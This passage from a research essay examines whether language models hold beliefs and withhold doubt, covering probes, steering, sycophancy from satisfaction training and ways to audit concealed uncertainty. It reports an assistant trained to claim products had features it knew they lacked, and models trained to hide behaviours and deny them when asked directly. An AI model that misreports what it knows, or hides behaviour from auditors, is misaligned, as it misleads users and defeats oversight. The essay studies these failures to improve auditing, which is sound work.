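The most important standard here is use, which is also the hardest to test. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining and asking whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. In this scenario, researchers then push the model's hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model switches to the newspaper, it was using that representation as a belief. The equivalent test for grammar is simple because a plural subject calls for a plural verb, but the right response to a belief also depends on the model's aims. For example, a truthful speaker and a deceiver both benefit from true beliefs but say different things.

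A signal that doesn't affect abstention may therefore still work as a belief elsewhere, for example by influencing a confidence rating. Ignoring a signal can be dishonest only if the signal guides other behaviour as a belief would but the model's assertions don't reflect it. A signal that affects nothing isn't a belief by this standard, so ignoring it isn't dishonest, and if a signal fully determines when the model abstains, the model isn't ignoring it. The entity features that Che and Li tested are poor candidates because the models hardly used them. The confidence in Kumaran and colleagues' two-stage model is a better candidate, though it already has some influence on whether the language model answers.

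Behaviour offers another way to look for beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 uncertain cases in three fields. One field was medicine, where the uncertain fact was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, given a stated threshold, the costs of errors or the terms of a bet. The researchers then tested whether one number per case, the degree of belief *z*, could predict all the replies. For decisions with an implied threshold *τ*, one version of their model is

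*logit P(act) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)]*,

where *logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x))*. A model that followed instructions exactly would have an *α* of zero and a very large *β*, so that it acted whenever *z* exceeded *τ*.

For highly capable models, *z* ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time on held-out replies. The probabilities these models stated were also fairly good measures of *z*, though the relationship was noisy in weaker models. The strongest models therefore behave much as if they had beliefs about the patient. But the uncertainty here is about the world, and a model could handle it well without recognising gaps in its own knowledge. A belief inferred from replies also can't include information that never affects those replies.

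### Claims a model neither believes nor disbelieves

Not believing a claim is different from believing it is false. Most truth probes label statements only as true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) added a third label, "neither", and tested probes on 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The "neither" statements were about invented things, for example "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

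Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classify invented statements as true or false. When such a probe gives a score of 0.5, the model may be undecided or the probe may be bad at reading it. The paper's method trains a separate probe for each of the three labels, looks at every token in the statement, and combines the results. It classified statements better and transferred better to new subjects. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which also counts against a single scale from true to false.

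If a model represents a claim about an unfamiliar cyclist's birthplace as neither true nor false, it doesn't contradict any belief by naming a town. It is bluffing rather than lying. However, every "neither" statement used invented words, so the probe may detect unfamiliar names and miss ordinary ignorance about real people. The steering tests also covered only directions for truth, so there is no evidence yet that models use the "neither" signal.

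### What other explanations predict

If a model is withholding its doubts, telling it to be candid should make it express them, unless it has some stronger reason not to. The instruction should not have this effect on a model that lacks access to its uncertainty signal, which may appear in the wrong layer, for instance, or only after the model has begun to answer. It could still make such a model abstain more often, so the prediction concerns *d′* (how well abstentions separate questions the model would get wrong from those it would get right), not the number of abstentions.

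Another explanation is indifference to truth, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human ratings produces "structural indifference" because it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone. That goes too far, since raters can also mark down errors they notice. But *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how training for user satisfaction can produce such indifference. Its shopping assistant had information that a product had the feature a customer wanted, information that it lacked the feature, or no information either way. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed in each case that the product had the feature.

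| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A lower threshold for saying yes explains part of this change. But *d′* between the first two rows also fell, from about 2.0 to 1.0, so the assistant's claims depended less on what it knew. Its answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggest that it still had most of the information but had become less committed to reporting it. An indifferent model should respond to a request for candour only as far as it has learned that candour pleases people. We might expect it to sound more cautious without becoming much more selective.

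Kalai and colleagues offer the more innocent explanation that models are always in "test-taking" mode. Students guess in exams when a blank answer scores nothing, and nobody considers this dishonest, because the examiner knows the convention. A chatbot's user may not know it and may mistake the guess for knowledge. If this explanation is right, changing the stated rules should be enough to change the model's behaviour, without any appeal to honesty. But a well-trained habit could persist under new rules, and DeepSeek-V3 kept guessing Kalai's birthday after being told to answer only if it knew.

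The instruction experiments rule out some of these explanations for some models. In Pramono and colleagues' video test, an instruction not to guess made GPT-5 Pro's abstentions much more selective, so the model can't have lacked access to the relevant information. Withholding and a guessing convention would both explain this result, but the convention is the simpler explanation because it doesn't require a motive to deceive. Qwen3-VL 8B became no more selective, which fits a lack of access better. Most of the small open models look more like Qwen than GPT-5 Pro, and "dishonest" is a poor description of them. It is fairer to say that GPT-5 Pro's default answers misrepresented its grounds for giving them, which is a fault by Şenol and colleagues' standard even without intent to mislead.

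### What successful and failed prompts show

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) treats knowledge as accessible if some prompt with the same meaning elicits it. Under this definition, one successful prompt is enough to show that the knowledge is accessible, while any number of failed prompts leaves the question open.

Admissions of ignorance need a stricter rule. Suppose a model says "I don't know" at random 5% of the time. If each question were reworded 50 times, the model would say it at least once for 92% of questions, including those it could answer. A successful prompt must therefore produce doubt mainly on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. It also must not supply the reason for doubt, as a warning that the question contains a flaw would. A prompt that meets both conditions shows that the model already had a disposition to admit ignorance selectively and that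 the right words could trigger it, but it doesn't show that the model was hiding anything before.

A failed prompt gives us much less information. Gemma 3 27B barely responded to a stated threshold until Kumaran and colleagues found a paraphrase that worked. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have the disposition or lack it, and that a typical prompt would reveal it 30% of the time in a model that has it. One failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to 41%. Ten independent failures would lower it to about 3%, but prompts by the same author share assumptions, so they tend to fail together. Even ten independent failures would be evidence only about what prompts can elicit. The hidden states could still contain the information, and a probe might find it.

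### Auditing by report and by probe

An auditor who relies on a model's own reports can learn something from an admission of doubt, but little from its absence. Asking can work well, and in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), asking a censored model to classify its own response was a strong baseline for detecting lies. But self-reports are least useful when a model has learned to conceal something. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes 13 models trained to have hidden behaviours, which they discuss openly in their written reasoning but deny when asked directly.

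The auditor's question can also change the model's answer. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) had four models rate 12 health claims, then showed them counterclaims from sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. The models barely changed their ratings of clearly false claims but often revised their ratings of exaggerated or absolute ones. An auditor who cites an expert while asking "are you sure?" may therefore create the doubt that the model then reports.

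For two open models, Qi and Lerman also compared stated confidence with how widely the model's probability was spread over the seven possible ratings. In Qwen3.5-9B, the mismatch between the two was weakly correlated with how easily the model changed its rating (0.18). In Llama 3.3 70B, the mismatch wasn't correlated with this, but the change in the spread was (0.19). Each correlation explains less than 4% of the variation, and the 192 data points for each model come from only 12 claims, so the difference between the models may be due to chance. Stated confidence and spread are also both measured from the model's output, so they don't show what a probe would have found.

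An auditor with a probe can flag risky answers without deciding what the model believes, because a flag only has to predict errors. To conclude that the model *knew* its answer was doubtful, the auditor also has to rule out cues in the question's wording, allow for the model neither believing nor disbelieving the answer, and show that changing the signal changes behaviour that a belief should guide. When a probe indicates doubt and the model reports none, the model may be concealing the doubt or unable to report it, or the probe may be wrong. Asking for candour in several different wordings, and scoring the replies by *d′* on questions with known answers, can help distinguish concealment from an inability to report doubt, though it helps less if the model has learned to deny doubt.
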